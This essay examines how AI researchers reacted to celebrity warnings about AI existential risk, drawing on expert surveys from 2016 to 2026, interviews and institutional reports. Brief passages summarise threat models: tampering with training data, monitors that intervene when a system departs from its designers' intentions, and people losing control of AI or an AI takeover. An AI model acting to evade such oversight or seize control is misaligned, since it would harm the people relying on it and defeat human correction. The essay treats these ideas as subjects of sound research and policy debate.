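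In another of their examples, researchers trained a system on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It usually worked well, but it recommended sending patients with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so they seldom appeared in the records as people who had needed further care. If doctors had followed the system's advice, they would have removed the treatment that made those patients look safe in the data.

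Crawford and Calo wanted researchers to study AI's effects on everyone it touched, from design through use and regulation, with help from fields such as law, sociology and anthropology. They argued persuasively that AI's present harms were real and that too few people were studying them. They gave much less evidence that fear of superintelligence caused this neglect. Musk's warnings do not explain why even researchers who rejected the idea of a singularity supported the use of relatively untested AI systems in hospitals and courts, as Crawford and Calo complained.

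### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The warnings might distract in at least two ways. People might worry less about biased algorithms after reading that AI could end the world. Or governments, universities and donors might spend money and time on superintelligence that they would otherwise have spent on present harms.

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested the first possibility in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits, then compared how concerned people were about different risks. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms. Participants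 were much more worried about the immediate risks than the catastrophic ones. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes concluded that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" take attention away from present problems.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, though it was collected when far more people had used AI than in 2016, and the participants read only a few headlines rather than years of news coverage. It also leaves the second possibility open, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, because the participants were not deciding what to fund or regulate.

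Calo's argument was about those decisions. He thought the strongest reason not to dwell on killer machines was opportunity cost, meaning what people give up by spending their time on them. If a legislature will hold ten hearings on AI whatever happens, a hearing on extinction replaces one on another topic. But if alarm about extinction persuades it to hold fifteen, there may be more hearings on biased algorithms too. Calo showed that attention to extinction could take time away from other problems, but not which of these situations policymakers were in.

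The coverage in July 2017 suggests that Musk gave researchers an audience for the harms he was supposedly distracting people from. Discover asked Etzioni and Walsh about Musk's speech for Scharping's article, and both brought up jobs, weapons or bias. Two magazine articles are weak evidence, though, and they show nothing about research budgets.

People still complain that the warnings distract. In 2023 the editors of Nature told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI posed risks today, a demand that *Big bang, low bar* criticizes. By then some critics also said that talk of extinction fed hype about AI and so attracted investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people worry. It adds that many people who worry about extinction also worry about present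 risks, and that this strengthens the case for oversight now.

### The field's measured response

The AAAI's leaders had in effect answered both objections before most people made them. Dietterich, its president, and Horvitz published *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* on 26 January 2015, less than two months after Hawking's BBC interview. They wrote that new technologies naturally produce new anxieties. *Rise of Concerns About AI*, the fuller version they published that October, sets out five classes of risk that they wanted researchers to concentrate on.

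- **Bugs.** Engineers need some way to guarantee that a system trained on examples will behave properly, even in situations its designers did not foresee. One idea was to have a separate process watch the system and intervene if it departed from the designers' intentions.
- **Cyberattacks.** Besides breaking into an AI system in the usual ways, an attacker could tamper with its training data or with the preferences its designers had given it.
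- **The "Sorcerer's Apprentice".** This is the problem of the car told to hurry to the airport. A system should work out what people intend, and stop to ask when it is unsure.
- **Shared autonomy.** A person who takes over suddenly from a machine may not understand what is happening. Investigators have linked airline accidents to confusion when pilots took over from autopilots.
- **Socioeconomic effects.** Automation may already have been widening the gap between economic output per person and typical wages.

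Dietterich and Horvitz ranked near-term problems above superintelligence. But one problem on their near-term list, the "Sorcerer's Apprentice," in which a system follows its instructions too literally, is a small-scale version of the one Russell warned about. Research on how a self-driving car should interpret an order to reach the airport as quickly as possible could help with both, so it is hard to say that either kind of research was taking time from the other.

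They had doubts about an intelligence explosion, but they conceded that nobody had done formal work to explore the possibility in depth and that machines that redesigned themselves might still make "significant jumps" in ability. They added that an autonomous system with access to financial markets, weapons or equipment for making biological molecules could be dangerous without being especially intelligent. They asked for deeper study of how people might lose control of AI, even temporarily, and said that if the risk proved significant the field must develop ways to reduce it. In an NPR interview quoted by Slate Star Codex, Horvitz had said he doubted that the assistants he was building could lead to a takeover, but he thought the stakes were high enough to justify some effort even if the chance was small.

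Three expert reports followed in 2016 and early 2017, generally expressing less concern. Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI (AI100) published its first report in September 2016. Its panel found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind and wrote mostly about how AI might change life in a typical North American city by 2030. That finding left open the possibility of a later threat, which the panel did little to explore.

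The White House report of October 2016, which drew on workshops that Crawford and Calo had helped to organize, accepted that general AI was at least decades away. It concluded that fears of superintelligence should have little effect on current policy, but described some attention to the possibility as prudent. It recommended addressing present risks to safety, security and privacy while investing in longer-term research. Rahwan took nearly the same position the following summer.

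JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon, conceded the least to the warners. In a report released in January 2017, it attributed claims of an existential threat to predictions about general AI, which it considered a small, well-known area of research with little success. But it also warned the Pentagon that deep-learning systems were hard to verify, explain and debug, a concern for their use in weapons, where a mistake could kill people well before superintelligence existed.

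## What researchers believed when surveyed

Reports like these set out what a few invited experts could agree on. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed a much larger group of researchers individually in May and June 2016, after Etzioni's poll but before his article about it. They emailed 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied.

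The invitation did not say what the survey was about, so people with strong views on AI risk had no special reason to open it. The researchers paid people to finish, and each respondent received a random selection of the questions. But the project had ties to one side of the dispute. Allan Dafoe, one of the five authors, joined Russell in writing the reply to Etzioni that autumn, and the Future of Life Institute, which Musk had funded, supported the work.

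### The answers about risk

Respondents read Russell's argument, largely in his own words and under his name, then answered three questions about it. They also said how much priority society should give to AI safety research, meaning research aimed mainly at reducing risks from AI systems rather than making them more capable. Another question described an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over research and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years.

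| Question (2016) | Answers |
|---|---|
| Does Russell's argument point at an important problem? | Not a real problem 11%; not important 19%; moderately important 31%; very important 34%; among the most important in the field 5% |
| How valuable is work on it today, compared with other AI problems? | Much less 22%; less 41%; equally 28%; more 7%; much more 1.4% |
| How hard is it, compared with other AI problems? | Much easier 7%; easier 19%; as hard 42%; harder 23%; much harder 10% |
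| How much should society prioritize AI safety research, compared with now? | Much less 5%; less 6%; about the same 41%; more 35%; much more 12% |
| How likely is the intelligence explosion argument to be broadly correct? | 0–20% likely: 26%; 21–40%: 24%; 41–60%: 21%; 61–80%: 17%; 81–100%: 12% |

Seventy percent of respondents thought Russell had found a problem that was at least moderately important. That is a lot of support for an argument whose best-known advocates, according to Brooks, did not work in AI. But 63 percent thought the problem less valuable to work on than others in the field, and only about 8 percent thought it more valuable. The most common view was therefore close to Ng's milder one, that the problem might be real but was not worth much effort yet. Etzioni was exaggerating when he told the Palm Springs audience in 2018 that starting to worry now was a fringe idea among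 AI scientists, since 36 percent had rated the work at least as valuable as other AI research.

Scott Alexander found the combination odd. He wrote on Slate Star Codex that if AI might turn out hostile to people, the problem should be near the top of the list. He wondered whether some researchers accepted each step of the argument but did not act on it because that would be a lot of work and make them look weird. He had no evidence for this, and a simpler explanation is that someone who expects human-level machines in 50 years can think Russell is right and still prefer to wait.

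The researchers also divided a total probability of 100 percent among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the survey defined as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median probabilities were 20 percent for an extremely good outcome, 25 percent for a good one, 20 percent for a neutral one, 10 percent for a bad one and 5 percent for an "extremely bad" one, with human extinction as the example. These figures do not add up to 100 because each median was taken separately. At least half of the respondents saw at least a 5 percent chance that their own field would lead to something like human extinction, although most expected it to turn out well.

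Nearly half of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, and 11 percent wanted it to have less. This is limited evidence of worry about extinction, because the survey's examples of such research ranged from existential risk to making algorithms easier to interpret and studying how the public could benefit from AI. A researcher who cared only about present systems could have answered "more". Still, Ng's claim that fear of AI was drawing resources to a phantom had little support among these researchers.

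They were also poor judges of what their colleagues thought. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports that more than half said they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive, yet their own forecasts ranged from near certainty by 2035 to a chance of 20 percent or less by 2100. Researchers who told reporters what "the field" believed may have sincerely mistaken their own opinion for everyone's.

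### What researchers thought other people got wrong

The survey did not mention Musk, Hawking or Gates. The two questions closest to the subject of celebrity messengers were how much of people's concern about future AI risks came from misunderstandings of AI research, and what the most important misunderstandings were. Of the 118 researchers who answered the multiple-choice question, most thought misunderstanding played a large role. Seventy-four then described a misunderstanding in their own words. AI Impacts sorted their replies into categories, counting some replies in more than one, for a total of 102 entries.

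The largest group, with 32 entries, was about how advanced AI was. These respondents thought people overrated existing systems or did not see how far away general AI was. Another 11 entries were about AI controlling or fighting people, 7 about people becoming obsolete, and 6 about AI being humanlike or sentient. Respondents blamed fiction in 7 entries and poor reporting in 5. Unlike most of their colleagues, two respondents thought people overestimated how far off strong AI was.

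Grace (2017), who led the survey, thought that the 32 entries mostly expressed a single view, which was that current AI looks impressive in the few examples people see, but those examples are a large part of what it can do, and nobody knows how to get from there to a machine that copes with the world as well as a rat does. She took this seriously and concluded that general AI was probably further away than she had thought. But she also suspected that many researchers assume nobody worries about something decades before it happens, and so often wrongly infer that anyone who is worried expects dangerous AI soon. Etzioni had made the reverse inference when he concluded from his colleagues' late dates that they saw no threat.

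Only 12 of the 102 entries mentioned films, hype or the press, and far more were about the technology itself. One might expect more researchers to mention those things if they had mainly been put off by the fame of the people giving the warnings. This suggests that most of these researchers disagreed with the public on substance, and probably would have whoever had given the warnings.

This result doesn't show that the messengers were harmless. A researcher annoyed by Musk's talk of demons might well have written that people overestimate AI, and AI Impacts would then have put the reply in the largest group. The question was about other people's errors, not about what had shaped the respondent's own opinion, which people are often bad at knowing. The question was also very broad. As Grace noted, "people's concerns" covered both Russell's mathematical point and reporters' worries about killer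 sex robots.

Later surveys repeated the multiple-choice question and published the figures. In 2023, 55 percent said that people's concerns came from misunderstandings "almost entirely" or "to a large extent", down slightly from 59 percent in 2022. Yet 70 percent of respondents in 2023 wanted more priority for AI safety research. Different random groups answered the two questions, but if both groups represent the same population, at least 25 percent of it held both views (55 + 70 − 100). Hassabis had similarly criticized Musk's comments while calling for preparation. A researcher's impatience with public fears is therefore weak evidence that they reject AI risk.

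### Walsh's experts and the public

Walsh's early 2017 survey of about 300 AI and robotics experts was mainly about jobs and did not include Russell's argument. The experts expected automation to threaten many occupations within two decades. Compared with the non-experts, though, they thought fewer occupations were at risk and expected human-level machines to arrive decades later. Walsh concluded that society might have more time to prepare than the public feared, and that public expectations might need dampening.

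This gives some support to the complaint that outsiders overrated AI, if the experts' dates are the standard. The comparison with the public is a little unfair, though. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Walsh recruited the non-experts from the online readers of an article about Libratus, a program that had just beaten professional poker players. These readers were probably more impressed by AI than most people.

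The AI experts in Walsh's survey came from general AI conferences, not from machine learning alone, and gave a median date of 2061 for an even chance of HLMI. The comparable date from the machine-learning researchers in the 2016 survey was 2057, so their forecasts do not seem specific to their specialty.

### How opinion moved after 2016

Grace's team asked nearly the same questions again in 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* covers 738 replies from authors at the same two conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers the 2023 replies from 2,778 people who had published in any of six conferences and journals.

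| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's problem is very important or among the most important in the field | 39% | 58% | 54% |
| It is harder than other AI problems | 33% | 57% | 57% |
| AI safety research should have more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Average chance of an extremely bad outcome | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
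| Even chance of HLMI by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

(The original paper's answers on safety research add up to 47 percent for 2016; the later publications put the figure at 49.)

Support for safety research rose by about 20 percentage points between 2016 and 2022. Only 167 people answered the question in 2016, so that year's figure could be off by about 8 points either way, but a rise this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The rise came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and support hardly changed afterward. The share who considered work on Russell's problem at least as valuable as other AI research also grew, from 36 percent in 2016 to 60 percent in 2022, though even in 2023 respondents did not generally rate it above other work.

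Researchers' concern and their forecasts changed at different times, contrary to Etzioni's assumption that worry simply followed timelines. Between 2016 and 2022, support for safety research grew substantially, while the expected date of HLMI moved by only one year. From 2022 to 2023, the date moved 13 years earlier, but support for safety research barely changed.

The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 percent throughout. The average rose in 2022 because a minority gave much higher answers. Grace (2023), in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, charted the replies and pointed to a "new big black bar of doom" at one end. By 2023 the average had fallen back to its 2016 level. After 2016, therefore, agreement that the problem mattered and deserved work grew more than the probability that a typical researcher gave to disaster.

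Another team, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers in 2019 for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). A strong majority favored prioritizing safety research, which suggests that much of the rise in support had happened by then. But the team reworded many of the questions, including the definition of HLMI, so its figures do not fit into the same series. The respondents' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2 percent. They also had little trust in Facebook to shape AI in the public interest, so Zuckerberg's reassurances may not have persuaded researchers much more than Musk's warnings did.

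In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and the major AI companies for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In the 2016 survey, half of the respondents had thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was more likely wrong than right. A hand-picked group of 25 cannot represent the whole field, and the academics among them were more skeptical of explosive growth than the company researchers were. Still, an intelligence explosion, which Dietterich and Horvitz had doubted in 2015, had become an ordinary concern in the companies building AI systems.

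In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that artificial general intelligence would exist before 2100 and, if it did, expected it by 2050. To qualify, a system had to outperform nine in ten human professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical, at no more than five times the cost, and most of the panel had to agree that it did. Of the experts, 57.5 percent expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 42 percent of the public.

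### How far to trust the answers

Small changes in wording moved the 2016 forecasts by decades. Some respondents estimated when machines would have an even chance of doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and their median answer was 40 years. Others first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then estimated when machines would have an even chance of being able to do every *occupation*. Their median answer was 90 years. The second date should not be later than the first, because a machine that can do every task can do every job.

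Answers also depended on whether researchers were asked how long it would take to reach a given probability of HLMI, or how probable it would be after a given number of years. The median respondent to the first version expected an even chance in 40 years, but people asked for the probability at 40 years said 30 percent rather than about 50. Grace and her co-authors averaged the two versions to get their paper's figure of 45 years. A newspaper could honestly have reported that AI experts expected human-level machines in four decades or in nine, but neither report would have been very informative.

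The 5 percent estimate for disaster may be unreliable too. It was the median answer for any "extremely bad" outcome, but headlines about the 2023 results reported it as the chance of AI wiping out humanity, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts. In 2022 a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, and some of those who wrote comments had disasters other than extinction in mind.

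People are also bad at estimating small probabilities. In one experiment by other researchers, college graduates gave answers nearly a million times lower when they first saw examples of rare events, such as the chance of being killed by lightning. Grace doubts that this explains her results. In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* defending the surveys, she points out that someone who means one in a million would more naturally write 0 or 1 than 5. Her reply is reasonable, though nobody seems to have tried the same experiment on AI researchers. Differently worded questions about extinction in the 2023 survey all produced medians of 5 or 10 percent, so the answer did not depend on one phrase.

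Most of the people invited never replied, and the response rate fell from 21 percent in 2016 to 17 percent in 2022 and 15 percent in 2023. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results would exaggerate concern. In 2016 Grace and her co-authors looked up 399 people who had not replied. These nonrespondents averaged 4,528 citations and 11.1 years in the field, compared with 2,741 citations and 8.6 years for respondents. The paper calls these differences small. Neither citations nor seniority predicted when respondents expected HLMI, but the paper does not say whether they predicted answers about Russell's argument.

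The 2023 data give a partial answer. Of all respondents, 58 percent gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, compared with 59 percent of those with 1,000 or more citations and 48 percent of those with 20 or more years in their field. A survey with more veterans would therefore have found slightly less concern. Researchers who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5 percent for extinction or something similarly severe, the same as everyone else. That figure therefore cannot be explained by a surplus of respondents with a special interest in AI risk.

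A separate survey in 2022 had a similar result. Of 327 researchers who had published in computational linguistics, a large minority (36 percent) agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey reached only about 5 percent of its target population, but different people ran it and asked a different question.

### How the forecasts fared

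Some of the 2016 forecasts can be checked ten years later. The researchers gave dates for 32 narrower abilities, two of them mathematical. Their median estimate was 35 years, or 2051, for an even chance that AI could match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard contest for university students. It was 50 years, or 2066, for an even chance that AI could routinely come up with and prove theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals. Other respondents, who gave probabilities instead of dates, put the chance of each within ten years at 5 percent.

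Grace and colleagues note that in July 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. People had posed those problems, so solving them doesn't show whether a machine can choose good theorems to prove. But proving them is much harder than most of the work published in journals, and on that part of the task the median forecast was wrong by about 40 years.

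Researchers were still making this mistake in 2023, when they expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. Panels have continued to underestimate AI since. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's experts predicted the length of the longest software task AI could complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The best system could complete tasks of 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median prediction was 3.4 hours. Less than three weeks later, a new Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours.

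Some forecasts were too early and others too late. In 2016 the median respondent gave even odds that a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee within five and a half years, but in 2023 researchers still expected this to happen in the future. The 2023 paper compares forecasts for 18 tasks with those from the earlier survey, and respondents had moved 15 of them to later dates. Machines could write high-school history essays a few years before 2026, the approximate date the 2016 group expected. An older poll was fairly accurate. In 1972 most of the people who answered a question at a London lecture series thought that human-level machines would take 50 years or more.

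These results weaken the researchers' main complaint about the public, which was that outsiders thought AI was closer to general ability than it was. The researchers knew the systems of 2016 far better than Musk or Hawking did, but their complaint also depended on a forecast, and they turned out to be poor forecasters, especially of the intellectual work they found hardest themselves. This made "not for many decades" a weak reason to dismiss the subject, even when most of the field agreed, although being wrong about theorems does not mean they were wrong about catastrophe.

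### Why the surveys cannot isolate the celebrities' effect

Nobody asked the same kinds of researchers the same questions before and after the warnings of 2014 and 2015, so the effect of those warnings on researchers' opinions can't be measured. The 2016 survey began more than a year after Gates's remarks on Reddit, and the only survey close enough for comparison is the one that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. The most-cited authors who answered that survey gave existential catastrophe an average chance of 8 percent, and the 2016 respondents gave an extremely bad outcome 9 percent. These similar figures don't establish that opinion stayed the same, because the earlier survey used a looser definition of HLMI and its figure comes from 29 eminent people, too few to reveal a shift of several points.

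Even with a perfect baseline, any change between the two surveys could have had other explanations. In that period, Bostrom published his book, Russell drafted the open letter, Musk paid for research and AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. Almost every researcher had heard of all this by May 2016, so there is no unexposed group for comparison. The warnings could also have attracted some researchers to the subject and repelled others, so that the effects cancelled out.

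The rise in concern after 2016 is also hard to interpret because the field itself changed. Half of the respondents in 2023 had worked in their main area of AI for five years or less. Many of them were not yet researchers when Zuckerberg and Musk were quarreling, so the later figures partly reflect the views of newcomers rather than changes of mind. In 2022 AI Impacts also contacted the people who had answered in 2016 and 2019, to compare the same individuals over time. This comparison can distinguish newcomers from people who changed their minds, but its first survey also came after the warnings.

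An experiment would be a better test of a messenger effect. It could randomly assign researchers to read the same paragraph about faulty objectives under Musk's name, Russell's name or no name, and then ask whether it described an important problem. Any difference between the groups would be due to the name. Grace and her colleagues randomized the wording of many of their forecasting questions, but they always presented the argument as Russell's. Their 70 percent therefore measures how researchers responded to an eminent colleague, and those researchers might have answered differently if the same words had come from Musk.

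## The case that celebrity messengers set acceptance back

The case against the celebrities is that they gave AI researchers a bad first impression of a good argument. Few practitioners had thought much about Russell's problem before 2014. Many then first read about it in news stories where a physicist or a car executive predicted the end of the human race and the reporter mentioned the Terminator. They dismissed it, some publicly, and were less willing to listen when Russell presented the technical version. On this view, the field would have accepted the argument years earlier if Russell and a few colleagues had made it quietly at conferences.

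Musk brought his wording, his fame and $10 million to the subject, but only harm done by his fame supports this case. The phrase "summoning the demon" would have irritated many researchers no matter who said it. The money funded research, including Conitzer's, and is unlikely to have turned anyone against the subject. Musk's fame could have done harm in two ways. It may have made researchers judge a claim more harshly, and it also determined which claims they heard, since few newspapers would have printed a graduate student's remark about demons.

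### Discounting the speaker

Researchers can't check every argument outside their specialty, so they often go by who is making it. David Duvenaud, a machine-learning professor in Toronto who has worked on AI safety, thought this was a particular difficulty for his subject. In Vael Gates's *Interview with David Duvenaud*, recorded in February 2022, he says that only argument can show the worth of such odd questions, and that "people should generally not trust themselves to evaluate arguments". (Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, is not to be confused with Bill Gates.)

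Someone who thinks this way will look at the speaker's credentials, as Brooks and Calo did. Reviewers were still doing so years later. The Next Web's *Human Compatible* (2020), a review of Russell's 2019 book of the same name, begins by noting that Hawking was not a computer scientist and that "Elon is, well, Elon". In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), Scott Alexander valued the same book partly as proof that a top computer scientist thought the subject worth a book. He could imagine his mother nodding along because a famous professor had written it. But he also praised Russell for starting from familiar problems, such as social media, whereas Bostrom had explored outlandish ones, such as a machine that freezes all of humanity because freezing people doesn't count as destroying them. Russell was a better messenger with a less alarming message, and the review doesn't show which of the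 two made his case easier to accept.

A researcher who thinks Musk knows nothing about AI should ignore his opinion, which would leave the argument for AI risk as credible as it was before he spoke. His warning sets acceptance back only if it makes the argument seem less credible than it would have if he had said nothing.

A celebrity messenger could set acceptance back by making a researcher wonder why no expert is making the argument. Suppose she gives an argument about AI risk a 20 percent chance of being sound. She thinks she would have a 40 percent chance of hearing it first from a celebrity rather than an expert if it were sound, and an 80 percent chance if it were unsound. After hearing it first from a celebrity, she should lower her estimate to (0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.8), or about 11 percent. The figures are invented, but they show how an ignorant messenger can make a sound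 argument less credible without anyone reasoning badly.

Her estimate would not fall if she knew that reporters quote celebrities whether or not experts agree with them. It should also recover once she learns that Russell makes the same argument. This kind of damage is therefore real but fairly easy to repair, at least among people who update their opinions as consistently as she does.

In *Interview with cvgig*, an anonymous computational neuroscientist interviewed by Vael Gates in March 2022 did discount Musk. Gates had asked whether researchers might reach general AI simply by enlarging existing systems, and the neuroscientist brought up Musk unprompted as an example of someone who pours money into the technology, sees things keep happening and is happy with that. The neuroscientist thought that people who saw how much work went into each small advance had more reason to expect a ceiling.

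The neuroscientist distrusted Musk's optimism about progress, though, not his alarm. Later in the conversation, Gates presented the core of Russell's argument, that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended and that this is dangerous. "Oh, I completely agree," the neuroscientist said. The researcher didn't work on the problem because of other interests and because there was no sign, in the researcher's view, that dangerous systems were close. This is only one person, but a low opinion of Musk's judgment doesn't seem to have made the researcher less receptive to Russell's argument.

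### The film version

Celebrity quotes may have done more harm by giving researchers the wrong claim to rebut. Even the Future of Life Institute, which had taken Musk's money, was uncomfortable with the coverage. In *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, posted on the institute's website in May 2015, Krakovna wrote that the media "relentlessly" focused on the concerns of Musk, Hawking and Gates, and pointed readers instead to Alexander's list of worried researchers.

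Experts sometimes argued against the films' picture of AI. The first AI100 report, from 2016, contrasted reality with the movies and said there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible", but Russell's argument doesn't involve a race or robots. Russell also collected replies that he had read or heard at conferences from well-known AI researchers. These included that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world, that machines have never killed millions of people and so never will, and that nothing in the universe, including intelligence, can be infinite. Such replies may work against someone who thinks any very clever machine is a monster, but they don't address the problem of a machine given a faulty objective.

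Vael Gates's interviews are the best evidence that the film version bothered ordinary researchers as well as famous ones. In February and March 2022, Gates spoke to 97 people, usually for 40 to 60 minutes. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates picked 92 of them at random from authors who submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences in 2021, and found the other five through recommendations. The invitation asked about the benefits and risks of AI in general but did not mention AI safety. Few people accepted, and Gates acknowledged in an online comment that this biased the sample towards friendly people.

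Vael Gates (2022) reported in *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI*, a talk about the first 86 interviews, that researchers very commonly expressed frustration with how the public saw AI. They seemed to run into a lot of talk about the Terminator and other frightening rhetoric, and some answered questions about general AI by saying this was not a Terminator situation. More than seven years after Musk's first tweet, only 41 percent of the full group had heard of "AI alignment", the usual name for the field that studies the serious version of the problem, how to make machines pursue what people actually want.

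Severin Field found a similar gap when he surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Sixty-three percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence", Bostrom's thesis that very different goals lead to the same intermediate ones, or knew only its name. People who knew the term were less likely to say that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. Field suggested that the public hears mostly cartoonish versions of the danger, while even experts don't read the technical literature.

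The correlation was weak, at −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary. And neither Field nor Vael Gates traced the film version of AI risk to celebrities. *The Terminator* came out in 1984, and reporters could have thought of it without Musk, although his remarks and Hawking's gave them many more occasions to mention it.

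Some evidence suggests that researchers responded better to a calm conversation. Five or six months after their interviews, 51 percent of Vael Gates's participants said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent said it had led them to do something new at work. This is consistent with the trouble having been how they first heard about the subject. But the study had no comparison group, participants were describing their own reactions to an interviewer who plainly cared about the answer, and friendly people are probably more inclined than most to say that a conversation was worthwhile.

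### Defending the field

Some researchers may have treated the warnings as an attack on their profession. Russell suspected this when he read the AI100 report's claim that superhuman machines were probably impossible. As far as he knew, serious AI researchers had never said so in public before, and the report gave no argument for it. He compared the claim to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He attributed it to "tribalism", an instinct to "circle the wagons" against perceived attacks on AI.

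A celebrity is more likely than a colleague to set off this instinct. When Russell raises a problem at a conference, the field is discussing its own work, but if Musk takes it to 50 million readers or a roomful of governors, researchers have to think about what politicians and funders will do next. Etzioni's response to Musk and Hawking fits this account. In a passage Russell quotes, he compared fear of killer robots to weavers throwing their shoes into mechanical looms, and said that when people do not know what a technology will do, "our fearful minds fill in the details".

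Russell answered that Turing, Wiener, Good and Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, had all raised concerns, so ignorance could hardly be the cause. He also defended Musk and Hawking, saying that Hawking knew how to reason scientifically and Musk had supervised and invested in many AI projects. Russell is the best witness to the researchers' defensive reaction, and he blamed the researchers for it.

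He also thought that researchers who feared for their field had more to fear from a disaster than from warnings about one. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, the nuclear industry almost stopped growing. Between 1991 and 2010, it added about a tenth as much net capacity each year as it had just before the accident. Italy gave up nuclear power altogether. An AI disaster might do the same to AI, so researchers who cared about the field's future had good reason to want somebody looking for faults.

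That is sound advice, but it does not show that researchers were wrong to worry about alarm as well. The field had lost its funding before without any accident, because people stopped believing its promises. Some of Vael Gates's interviewees worried about another AI winter, though Gates did not report that they expected warnings to cause one. Fear of regulation also explains little of the early backlash, because Musk made his most prominent request for regulation in July 2017, after Ng, Etzioni and the AI100 panel had all taken their positions. Russell only suspected tribalism. Some of the replies were weak enough to make his suspicion plausible, but people also make weak arguments when they are in a hurry or think a question is silly.

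### Reputations and careers

A researcher who has ridiculed an idea in front of reporters has more to lose by changing his mind than one who has kept quiet. If celebrity warnings led senior researchers to commit themselves early against the idea, the warnings could have kept delaying acceptance long after the headlines were forgotten. The later views of some skeptics are consistent with this. Ng, who had joked about Mars, had not changed his view by 2023, and LeCun became blunter. Bengio had presented his doubts about superintelligence as only an informed guess, and Field lists him among the prominent researchers who now argue that intelligent machines could endanger civilization.

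Three people are too few to show a pattern. Someone who is very sure of an opinion is also more likely both to joke about the alternative and to keep the opinion for a decade, so Ng's jokes may have reflected his confidence without helping to preserve it.

Younger researchers might also have concluded from the mockery that the subject was bad for their careers. Duvenaud's comments offer only limited support for this. He thought status was probably his own main motive for his work, so he would have been well placed to notice any stigma around AI safety. He did say that some people stayed out of the field, but he said this was because it was "so obscure right now", which is a problem a famous advocate ought to reduce. His own fear was that AI safety would become prestigious and attract people who cared more about status than results. He thought fields were usually at their best just before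 that happened.

Duvenaud also regretted abandoning some safety papers halfway through. One idea was about a machine that learns what people want from what they do. If a driver crashes because he is distracted, the machine must not conclude that he wanted to crash. After thinking about such points for a while, Duvenaud found them too obvious to publish. Other people then published almost the same papers, which turned out to be useful. A sympathetic researcher therefore contributed less than he might have, for reasons unrelated to Musk.

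Allan Dafoe, by then at Oxford, told Metz in 2018 that people could now discuss the dangers of AI without seeming "lost in science fiction". His remark implies that there had been a stigma and that it had faded within four years of Musk's first warnings, but Dafoe did not say that Musk had caused the stigma. Philosophers and futurists had been writing about superintelligence for decades, and many people had thought they were lost in science fiction too.

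### The movement's own extremists

People who work on AI safety think bad messengers have put others off, but they mostly mean their own colleagues. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked each of them whether the movement had made any big mistakes. A common answer was that it had put people off by pushing weird or extreme views.

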